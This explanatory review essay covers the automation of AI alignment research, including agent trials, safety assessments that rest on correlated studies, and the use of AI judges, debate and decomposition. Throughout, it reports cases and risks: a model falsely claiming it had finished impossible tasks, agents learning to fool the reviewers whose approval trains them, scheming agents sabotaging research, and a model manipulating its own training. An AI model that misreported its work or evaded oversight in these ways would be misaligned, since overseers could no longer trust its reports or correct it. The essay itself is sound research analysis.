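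People had also decided beforehand which failures mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark for agents to improve against.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The last part of the trial came closer to how companies might use automated research. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the alignment audit. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

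This is a much better result on a production model than the first trial's half a point, but it depends on the audit, which relied on AI judges. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing its score on that audit, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems outside the ten failures. The two models' similar scores therefore don't mean they were similarly safe in other respects.

The agents in the trial were also not asked to decide whether the finished model was safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues expect an automated research programme to end in an overall safety assessment, a probability estimate based on all the evidence. People disagree about whether results like these could be combined into such an assessment.

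### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did far worse in a test that gave it a question but no number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it has seen before.

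An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and moved on to less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

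The reviewer of the second paper called its main argument "a huge leap" because the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would.

The agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the agent had picked its examples by hand. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw no chance of acceptance. One external AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

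AI judges had a similar problem with research proposals, weighing their qualities differently than researchers did. The agents mostly responded to objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas an agent that knew which objection was fatal might have started again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers' rejections don't prove much, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

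The agents were at least honest about their failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the reviews, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

### How far the contrast can be trusted

Opus 4.8 succeeded at reducing ten alignment failures in one study but failed at two open-ended questions in another. This fits the worry that AI becomes capable first where results are easy to check, but the studies differed in other ways too.

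The two trials had different standards of success. In the Anthropic trial, an agent succeeded by improving on an untrained model and on other people's untested ideas. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Such a conference might also have rejected many of the methods for reducing sycophancy that agents in the Anthropic trial produced, since nearly all of them used a known technique. Those agents also made about 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the study by Kirgis and colleagues produced one paper for each open-ended question.

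*TasteVal* ran a cleaner test by giving agents the same problem with and without a score. Two Claude models lost at least half of their efficiency without the score, which is a large loss but less dramatic than the difference between these two studies.

The open-ended study also had only two questions and no human comparison. A researcher given only six days might have written a bad paper too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which might have influenced how they designed the study and read the results. They published most of the material so that others can judge it.

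The researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for agents, and saw most of the same problems. The new agent found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models may well do better.

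Before the study, twelve of its co-authors predicted the results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Even specialists may underestimate how well agents do the parts of research that can be checked.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine learning papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the work. The fourth was accepted after human and AI review at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. The three failures are as informative as the acceptance because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer could submit many and announce only the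 ones that get in.

### What companies let agents decide

Trials show what agents can do under test conditions, but companies' own use of them is harder to observe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found no evidence that four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas, which is consistent with the trial results. Practice may have changed since then.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because an agent can lead a project that people have chosen. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it is often unclear who led a piece of work. A model might give the agent that wrote the code too much credit relative to the person who saw what was wrong with it. If the same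 kind of model rated both months, such a bias would probably affect both figures, so the rise is more believable than the exact level.

A smaller internal test comes closer to measuring research taste. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article presents this as a test of whether Claude could choose a *better* step, but matching a researcher's choice doesn't show that Claude can improve on it. When the two disagree, Anthropic could try both steps to see which leads further. This would be practical for experiments that take an afternoon.

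## The dispute over safety assessments built on automated research

If a company handed much more of its alignment research to AI than Anthropic did in its trials, it would have to rely largely on the agents' own studies to judge whether a new model was safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents was scheming. Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith are more hopeful about automated research. Both published their views before the Bowkis paper appeared in May 2026, so they weren't replying to it, but they disagree with it on points that affect how much of this research a company should hand to AI.

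### How an honest assessment could go wrong

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise resembles proposals by Leike, Carlsmith and others. A company starts with an AI agent that it has good reason to think isn't scheming. This agent and the company's researchers work out how to align a slightly more capable one, then write an overall safety assessment of how likely the new agent is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agent and puts it to work on aligning the next. The company repeats this until it reaches superintelligence, hoping that each step is small enough for the previous agent to manage.

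Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks finished and an assessment that looks reassuring, when one or both contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. They set aside two other possibilities. The first agent might be scheming after all and sabotage the research, or the agents and researchers might find no way to align the next agent, in which case they would know they had failed and could stop.

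Some of these mistakes would come from measurement. Researchers can't give a powerful AI system a chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose the new agent answers 10,000 test questions honestly. A program can count the answers, but someone still has to judge whether the agent would be as honest while running the company's servers, where a lie might never be discovered. If researchers tend to read too much into such tests, agents trained on their approval will learn to do the same.

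Other mistakes would come from combining the evidence. Even if every study were correct, the assessment could still be far too confident because the studies share an assumption.

People at the company would make fewer of these judgments over time. Early on, agents would run experiments and improve scores while people chose the targets and weighed the results. Later, agents would propose new lines of research, invent new measures of alignment and draft the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role at that point to a funding body's when it reviews work it has paid for, so the company's researchers would have much the same problem as the foundation. A flaw in a measure invented by an agent would also affect every later study that used that measure.

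Human research contains mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training agents on reviewers' approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and shared assumptions are harder to spot in a thousand papers than in ten. Eventually the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

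The evidence for this part of the argument is mostly indirect. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of cases. This shows that models produce misleading work, but not how many errors go undetected, because researchers caught these false reports. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

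An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose the company's researchers start with a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Ten studies look for signs of scheming and find none. An agent that isn't scheming would pass every study, while a scheming one would pass each study half the time, so each pass halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds after all ten are

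0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

which is a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the same theory of how training shapes a model's character, which is close to an example that Bowkis and colleagues give. There is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and if it is, a scheming agent would pass all ten studies. The odds are then

0.25 × (0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

which is a probability of about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. (It is slightly more than 10% of the original 20% because ten clean results are themselves a little more likely if the studies can't detect anything.) Nobody has made a mistake in any of the studies. The mistake would be to treat them as independent.

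| Studies that found no scheming | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if there is a 10% risk that they share a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After the first five or so, more studies of the same kind hardly help. This is a problem for a company whose main advantage is that its agents can run many studies cheaply.

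The company would do much better to test the theory. If it could reduce the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, its ten existing studies would leave a 0.3% chance of scheming. It could also split its studies between two unrelated theories, with five depending on each. If each theory had a 10% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would be about 0.4%.

Both remedies require the researchers to know what their studies have in common. Some links are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others are harder to see because they come from the agents' shared weights and training data, the reviewers' shared biases, or concepts used across the whole field. Bowkis and colleagues add that links can appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed agents couldn't do this would become unreliable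 at once.

The 10% is also a matter of judgment. None of the studies measured it, yet the assessment would depend mostly on it. Replacing it with 1% gives a risk of 0.3%, and replacing it with 30% gives 7%, so two reviewers who agreed about every study could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 25.

A company could try to avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but then it would have to trust whoever picked them, which might be an AI agent. Safety engineers in other fields diagram how pieces of evidence depend on each other and calculate the overall risk from the diagrams. This should help with the dependencies that people know about.

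Human researchers also share assumptions, so the example supports caution about any safety assessment. Whether AI-run research would be worse depends on how similar the agents' mistakes are. On RuVerBench, three leading judges from different companies made largely different mistakes, which suggests a company could gain a good deal by using other companies' models to check its own. But that test covered clear criteria, not theories about how models work.

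### Why repeated testing may not fix it

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin explains why alignment research, unlike physics, may not be able to rely on later experiments to correct its mistakes, and why that would matter even if AI could do the research well. Alignment research has to be ready in time for each new level of capability, so it needs to keep up with capabilities research.

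Griffin describes a trade-off between tests that are safe and tests that are direct. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it would do to a patient, while the direct test of giving it to the patient could be fatal. Companies working on capabilities can usually find a test in between, because their failures mostly cost money. Even the quality of a document about company culture might eventually show up in profits.

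Releasing a superintelligent system would be the most direct test of its alignment, but it could end in catastrophe. Safer tests, such as whether a piece of alignment research looks good to human reviewers, may reward the wrong thing. If alignment remained harder to test than capabilities while AI systems improved each other, capabilities could advance faster than alignment, and automated alignment research could fail even if the problem was solvable.

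The difference between feedback on alignment and feedback on capabilities is probably smaller for today's models. Millions of people use them, and when they misbehave, developers can usually find out and retrain them without a disaster. Feedback on capabilities isn't always good either. A business strategy may take years to make or lose money, and Carlsmith points out that such slow and scarce results are hard to train on. Griffin treats it as an open question whether alignment researchers can find tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback, and thinks their hopes of keeping up depend on the answer.

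### Leike's case for a human-level researcher

*Alignment is not solved* argues that much alignment research already has such tasks. Researchers can measure progress on weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, and the alignment of released models by automated audits. They can test safeguards meant to contain a misbehaving model by having other models attack those safeguards. For other research, Leike thinks they could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and fix its loopholes until it becomes hard to cheat.

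Leike also plays down the importance of research taste, because decisions that need it take up very little of the time his team spends on alignment research. Automating the engineering would let the same people get much more done even if they still made all those decisions themselves. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

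This is a good argument for using agents, but it doesn't show that taste is unimportant. The foundation might spend two weeks a year choosing research programmes and the other fifty administering them, but a bad choice would still waste the whole year. Similarly, the decision to release a model may take only one meeting.

Leike's most important argument is that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Because the model would work at a human level in their own field, they could read and understand what it did. If people could in principle have solved the rest of the problem, the model could too. Leike had already proposed this more modest goal in 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

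If Leike is right, people would never have to review research far beyond their understanding. But before handing over the work, they would have to decide that the model deserved more trust than they themselves did. That decision is itself a safety assessment, and the whole plan depends on getting it right. People would have to make it with substitute measures and overlapping evidence, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. The assessment should be easier at this stage than later, because people can still follow the model's work and a model at human level is less dangerous than a superintelligence.

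Leike's measures are open to dispute too. A reader of the post objected that one can calculate the performance gap recovered, but it doesn't capture the hard part of the problem. Some of Leike's colleagues also seem cautious. The August trial on ten alignment failures had authors at Anthropic, and Chen and colleagues contrast its measurable problems with ones that are hard to supervise. Their example of a hard-to-supervise problem is scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on work they can't easily judge. Leike had listed scalable oversight among the areas where progress is measurable. Both can be right, since researchers may have a score for part of a problem without knowing how much of the problem it covers.

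In an April post on X, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He thinks measurable tasks don't cover everything but may be enough to get started.

### Carlsmith's order of work

Carlsmith has a similar goal and says more about how to reach it. He is fairly confident that companies can safely automate normal science and work that only has to improve a metric. He proposes using both to help evaluate conceptual research, which people can otherwise judge only by thinking about it.

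He distinguishes between checking a piece of work and checking the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read the book, or can look into the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Most people have to rely on the professors. If nobody can tell whether an agent's argument about AI risk is sound, researchers can ask what kind of agent it is. They could look inside the model, or compare how it behaves on tasks they can check and tasks they can't. These are largely experimental questions, so a company with thousands of automated researchers could investigate them on a huge scale.

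These methods are hard to test on conceptual questions. Carlsmith admits that philosophy and futurism offer few known answers to test against, and that researchers may have to test their methods in other fields and hope that the results carry over. The experiments on training proxies give mixed support for that hope.

He has a stronger reply to those who think people should do the research themselves. Human researchers could solve alignment without AI only if they could recognise a solution, which requires some ability to evaluate alignment research. They would also be slow. If AI greatly sped up capabilities work while safety research had to wait for people, the researchers would probably run out of time unless companies held back. So a company should compare automated research with what people could realistically do instead, not with a perfect assessment.

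Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in this reply. People who review a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may not have good reason to think the same of an AI. Researchers also disagree about which alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose judgment a "human-level" AI researcher should match.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that even the safety assessment of a human-level researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that this won't take major conceptual advances. In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, he compared the task to rocket engineering and nuclear safety, where engineers understand their systems well enough to predict how they will behave in conditions they can't risk testing. Bowkis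 and colleagues would presumably answer that nobody yet understands AI models that well. Carlsmith's own plan is to use automated research to improve that understanding.

### Pfau's objection and Leike's answers

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, had raised several objections with Leike in the comments on *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that science is trustworthy mainly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and much less because individual scientists have good judgment. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of a field's research, the field would lose that protection.

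He also objected that Leike treats fuzzy judgment as a separate step that people could check. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Nobody has time to review all of them, so errors could enter anywhere, including in work that seems to have a clear right answer.

Leike agreed that shared errors are a real concern. He expects a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still review the important results, so that people can notice the agents' habitual mistakes and adjust the instructions. That should work for mistakes that people recognise when they see them, but not for an assumption that the reviewers share.

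Leike answered that most of the small choices probably don't matter much. How well this answers Pfau depends partly on how many of them could change a study's conclusion. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices in a study and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong in a way that reviewers miss. The chance of at least one such error is 87%. But if only two of the choices could change the conclusion, the chance that it is affected is about 2%, and if 20 could, it is about 18%. If the same model ran ten studies, it might also make the same wrong choice in all of them, in which case the errors wouldn't average out.

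Leike conceded that getting better work out of models on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's weakest points, and said he would like more people to work on it.

Pfau had also worried that models' judgment would get worse as they moved beyond work that people have done and explained. Leike replied that a human-level researcher wouldn't have to go far beyond that work, and that Anthropic could collect training data from its own alignment researchers. That data may be noisy, because the safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed.

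In response, Pfau raised almost the opposite problem. An agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week might develop excellent taste that it can't explain, much as senior scientists often can't say why a project looks promising. The company would have trouble telling such taste from confident error. It would have to either let the agent follow its taste unchecked or insist on reasons that people can follow, which would lose much of the benefit if the taste is good.

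### Responses since May 2026

Chen and colleagues accept the warning for hard-to-supervise research but argue that it doesn't apply to the ten failures they studied, which had evaluations fixed in advance. They also required each agent to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, a precaution that could be useful more widely. The agent couldn't change the paper afterwards, so it couldn't invent a new rationale to fit the outcome. Another model checked that the code matched the description. These steps make individual studies more trustworthy, but they can't show how much evidence ten of them provide together.

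Despite their criticisms, Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, another of the paper's authors, have helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to invest heavily in automated alignment research. Its founders want to combine experiments with mathematical theory, so that research has to pass two different kinds of check. This would be like dividing the ten studies in the earlier example between two theories. They hope the theory will also help people choose which automated research to pursue, though their proofs will be about simplified models of AI and can't establish that a real system is safe. They say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even with agents that aren't scheming.

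In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving said that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because software can check proofs. He also described the risk of using a fixed judge to train an increasingly capable system. A Go program that trains only against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Human reviewers also can't improve much, so an agent that trains on their approval for long enough may learn to fool them.

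Irving expects AI to lag on fuzzy tasks by less than a few years, mainly because companies will keep collecting data on more kinds of work. He thinks this makes the problem more urgent, because superintelligence could then arrive within two or three years, before anyone has a reliable way to supervise it.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) more bluntly rejects fully automating alignment research. It argues that building a system to do all later alignment research would be the last alignment work people ever do, and that nobody would correct the system if it were misaligned. The paper grants that automated research would be better than nothing if AI is going to improve itself anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

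This objection is much stronger against a complete handover than against what Leike and Carlsmith propose. Carlsmith distinguishes having a human-level AI researcher from letting it work without human checks. But the distinction matters only while the checks work. If people kept approving research they no longer understood, the company would in practice have handed over the work.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

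Leike and Pfau's disagreement about small choices is the easiest to test. Researchers could take a hundred finished studies, have an agent change one ordinary choice at a time, and count how often the conclusion changed. If it rarely did, Pfau's objection would be much weaker.

They could also measure how many errors get through review. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one group use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another group, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. Like the planted faults in REFLECT, this would cover only errors that somebody thought of, but it would be much better than relying on examples of errors that people happened to catch.

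Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can combine overlapping evidence by giving them sets of related events to forecast. An agent might forecast the results in ten neighbouring constituencies and the chance that one party wins all ten. If it treated the constituencies as independent, it might forecast each result well but greatly underestimate the chance of one party winning them all. Agents that consistently got this right would be better candidates for drafting a safety assessment, although voters' behaviour is far better understood than scheming.

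Researchers could also test whether AI agents share more errors with one another than human research teams do. They could have several agents and several human teams investigate questions whose answers came out after the agents' training, then compare how often members of each group made the same mistake as others in their group.

There is little data on how fast AI is improving at fuzzy work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that many people believe progress on it has stalled while verifiable skills have improved rapidly, and that he wished he could look up the progress curves for both. *TasteVal* found similar growth whether the score was visible or hidden, but it covered only four tasks and two models.

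Experiments on today's models can't settle how models will behave beyond human level. Irving recalls disagreeing about this with Dario Amodei in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving expected a sharp change once people could no longer supervise it, and pointed out that all the evidence would come from before the change. Both views predict good behaviour up to that point, so more good results from human-level systems would do little to decide between them.

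People could also agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what to do. Given an estimated 2.5% chance that a model is scheming, a company might release it because a less careful competitor is about to release its own, while a government might consider the risk far too high.

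## Deciding which judgments to hand to an AI evaluator

How much risk is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost, in everyday uses of AI judges as well as in the release of a new model. A team therefore needs to know more than how accurate a judge is before relying on it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Can the team measure the judge's error rate on cases like this one?
2. Will results arrive in time to correct the judge?
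3. What does an accepted error cost, and can anyone undo it?
4. Does the judge share errors with the system it is judging?
5. How good are the people who would otherwise do the job?

The order of the questions matters because a good answer to an early one makes the later ones less important. A team that can measure the judge's error rate can calculate whether to use it. A team that can't measure it but sees results quickly can still notice a bad judge and replace it before it does much damage. If results also come late, the team has to consider how bad a mistake could be, whether the judge shares the blind spots of the system it is judging, and whether people would do any better.

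| | Sorting program | Five-year research proposal | Release of a new AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable error rate? | Yes, by running tests | Roughly, on a few old programmes | Only for parts of the assessment |
| Results in time? | Within seconds | After years | Perhaps not before the harm |
| Cost of an accepted error? | Small, and a programmer can fix it | Large, and mostly lost for good | Possibly catastrophic |
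| Shared errors? | Likely, but tests don't share them | Likely if a similar model helped write it | Likely if a similar model did the research |
| Human alternative? | Good but slow | Doubtful | Probably flawed too |

### What a missed error costs

A simple formula adds the cost of reviewing a piece of work to the expected cost of missing a fault in it:

expected cost = review cost + (share of bad work × miss rate × loss)

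The miss rate is the share of bad work that the reviewer accepts, and the loss is the harm each accepted piece of bad work causes. The formula leaves out good work that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose that 10% of the work is bad, that missing a bad computer program costs a company $2,000, and that missing a bad research programme costs the foundation $1,000,000. If an AI judge costs $1 per program and misses 1% of the bad ones, the expected cost per program is $1 + (0.10 × 0.01 × $2,000) = $3. The table gives the other results, and all the figures used are invented.

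| Work | Reviewer | Review cost | Miss rate | Expected cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | AI judge | $1 | 1% | $3 |
| Program | Person | $100 | 5% | $110 |
| Research proposal | AI judge | $1 | Between 10% and 50% | About $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Research proposal | Person | $100 | 30% | $30,100 |

For programs, the AI judge would be cheaper even if it missed half of the bad ones, so the company hardly needs to know its miss rate. For proposals, the review fee is negligible. The AI judge is the better choice only if it misses fewer than about 30% of bad proposals, and the foundation doesn't know whether it does.

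The foundation could also use both reviewers and reject any proposal that either of them rejects. If each misses 30% of bad proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% get past both, and the expected cost falls to about $9,100. If the AI judge catches nothing that the person missed, the foundation has wasted a dollar. So when nobody knows the AI judge's miss rate, it can be sensible to add it as a second reviewer, but not to replace the person with it.

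An AI judge can have a low miss rate and still wrongly reject good proposals. Under strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every research proposal, so its miss rate was zero. The foundation would do better to have a person consider the AI judge's objections than to let the judge veto proposals.

### How many known cases it takes

To measure a miss rate, a team needs bad work that it already knows to be bad. If a judge's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n bad items is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate of a judge with a perfect record:

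m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Bad items, all caught | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Only the bad items count, so if 10% are bad, the company needs about 3,000 software programs to find 300 bad ones, which unit tests can identify quickly. At the same rate, the foundation's archive of 200 programmes would contain about 20 bad ones.

Twenty could be enough if the AI judge caught them all, because that would suggest a miss rate below 14%, well under the 30% assumed for people. But if it missed six, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and the foundation still couldn't tell whether the judge misses more or less than people do.

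The archive also can't show how good the human reviewers are, because it contains only programmes that they approved. To compare them fairly with the AI judge, the foundation would have to give both the same mixture of proposals, whose quality it had established in some other way.

Small tests can also make an AI judge look as good as people when it isn't. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) discusses a benchmark whose creators compared an AI judge with ten experts. The judge's scores didn't differ from the experts' scores significantly more than the experts' scores differed from one another. The survey points out that this doesn't show that the judge is equivalent to the experts, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

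A measured miss rate applies only to the judge and the kind of case the team tested. In 18 comparisons between a judge and the next larger or newer version of the same model, Yang and colleagues found only two reliable improvements after correcting for the number of comparisons. No judge was best on all four datasets. A team that upgrades its judge should therefore measure its miss rate again. They also want anyone who publishes an AI judge's results to report which cases it judged, how often swapping the answers changed its verdict, and how closely its repeated mistakes agreed.

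### Sending doubtful cases to people

A team can split judgments between an AI evaluator and people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had sentences written by Google's Gemini models checked for accuracy. An AI judge decided the cases it was confident about, and online workers with no special training in fact-checking decided the rest. The AI judge searched the web and checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that agreed with the most common verdict.

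| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with the lowest AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |

The AI judge was more accurate than people overall but less accurate on the 280 sentences it was unsure about. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the people search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it further, to 91.3%. When they also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the workers gained practice, even the search results stopped helping, so a team would have to keep testing whether its arrangement still works.

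This approach requires a judge that is less confident when it is wrong, because a judge that makes the same mistake 50 times looks certain and the case never reaches a person. The approach may suit fact-checking on the web well, since different searches can turn up different evidence, but it might work much less well for research proposals. When Yang and colleagues had judges vote repeatedly on deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between a judge's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and about 0.7 for another.

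In practice, teams may decide when to consult experts mainly by how much of the experts' time they can get. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. In three 90-minute workshops, teaching experts helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. The team then asked experts to rate answers by those criteria, but this proved too tedious because the experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each rating.

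The developers therefore took over the manual ratings, since they felt they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. An AI judge used the same criteria to compare the chatbot with another model, and the developers rewrote the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

This was a reasonable use of a few hours of experts' time. But a judge adjusted to fit a set of ratings will usually match those ratings better than new ones, so a team should set aside some expert ratings to test it. One team's example can't show how common this practice is.

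People may also need help deciding what to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants were supposed to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, but mostly started grading the tests themselves. Some then suggested concentrating on unusual answers, on tests with no marks or full marks, and on cases where a low mark from the AI would make a student fail. Errors in these cases are likely or especially harmful. A supervisor should also check a few tests at random, because people can't target kinds of error they don't expect.

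### Splitting a judgment into parts

If a judgment is too vague to measure, a team can try to split it into parts that are easier to check. Instead of asking only whether a proposal is good, the foundation could ask whether it has a control group, whether its sample is large enough and whether somebody has already done the study.

Splitting a judgment into parts works well when the parts are factual. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method that splits a complicated search question into separate requirements and checks each candidate answer against them. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 verdicts that GPT-5-mini gave on individual requirements. The gain can be modest when the parts call for more judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an AI judge assessed coding agents' work on three separate criteria, such as whether the work met all the requirements. Each criterion alone gave 75.2%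 to 76.4% accuracy, and all three together gave 78.3%.

Splitting a claim into parts can also make verification worse. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable, since errors in those verdicts otherwise carry over to the verdict on the whole claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking methods, calls the evidence on splitting mixed.

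In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges often took one side on claims for which the evidence conflicted. Making them break down the evidence first corrected 42% to 55% of these verdicts, depending on the judge. But one judge stopped wrongly taking sides on 17 claims and started wrongly reporting conflict on 11 others, so the change mostly made it report conflict more often and did little to improve its ability to identify which claims had conflicting evidence.

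A reviewer who checks only the parts can miss a fault in how they fit together. Suppose a proposal's budget covers three researchers but its timetable requires six. Each section makes sense alone, but the plan can't work. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) explains why checking groups of claims separately can't rule out such contradictions. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of AI agents for research in mathematics, therefore reviews a whole proof after reviewing its sections. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) looks for errors in the full solution as well as in smaller and smaller pieces of it.

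Adding up the scores for a rubric's items creates another problem. If six of ten items reward clear writing in slightly different ways, a well-written bad proposal will score highly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reduces this double counting by giving less weight to items whose scores tend to rise and fall together, and finds that AI judges become more accurate. This method requires enough examples to see which items overlap, and a safety assessment may depend on overlaps that nobody has noticed.

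Bowkis and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some of the parts will be fuzzy too, such as how much people can learn about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller one. They still think splitting is useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research.

### Having models debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. The judge would then only need to follow the argument rather than find the flaw alone.

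In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

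The result is encouraging but less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. The group had only about 90 people, so its final 57.6% could still be consistent with guessing. When Carro and colleagues pooled the group with others who had read debates, 61.3% ended up with the right answer, which is more clearly better than chance.

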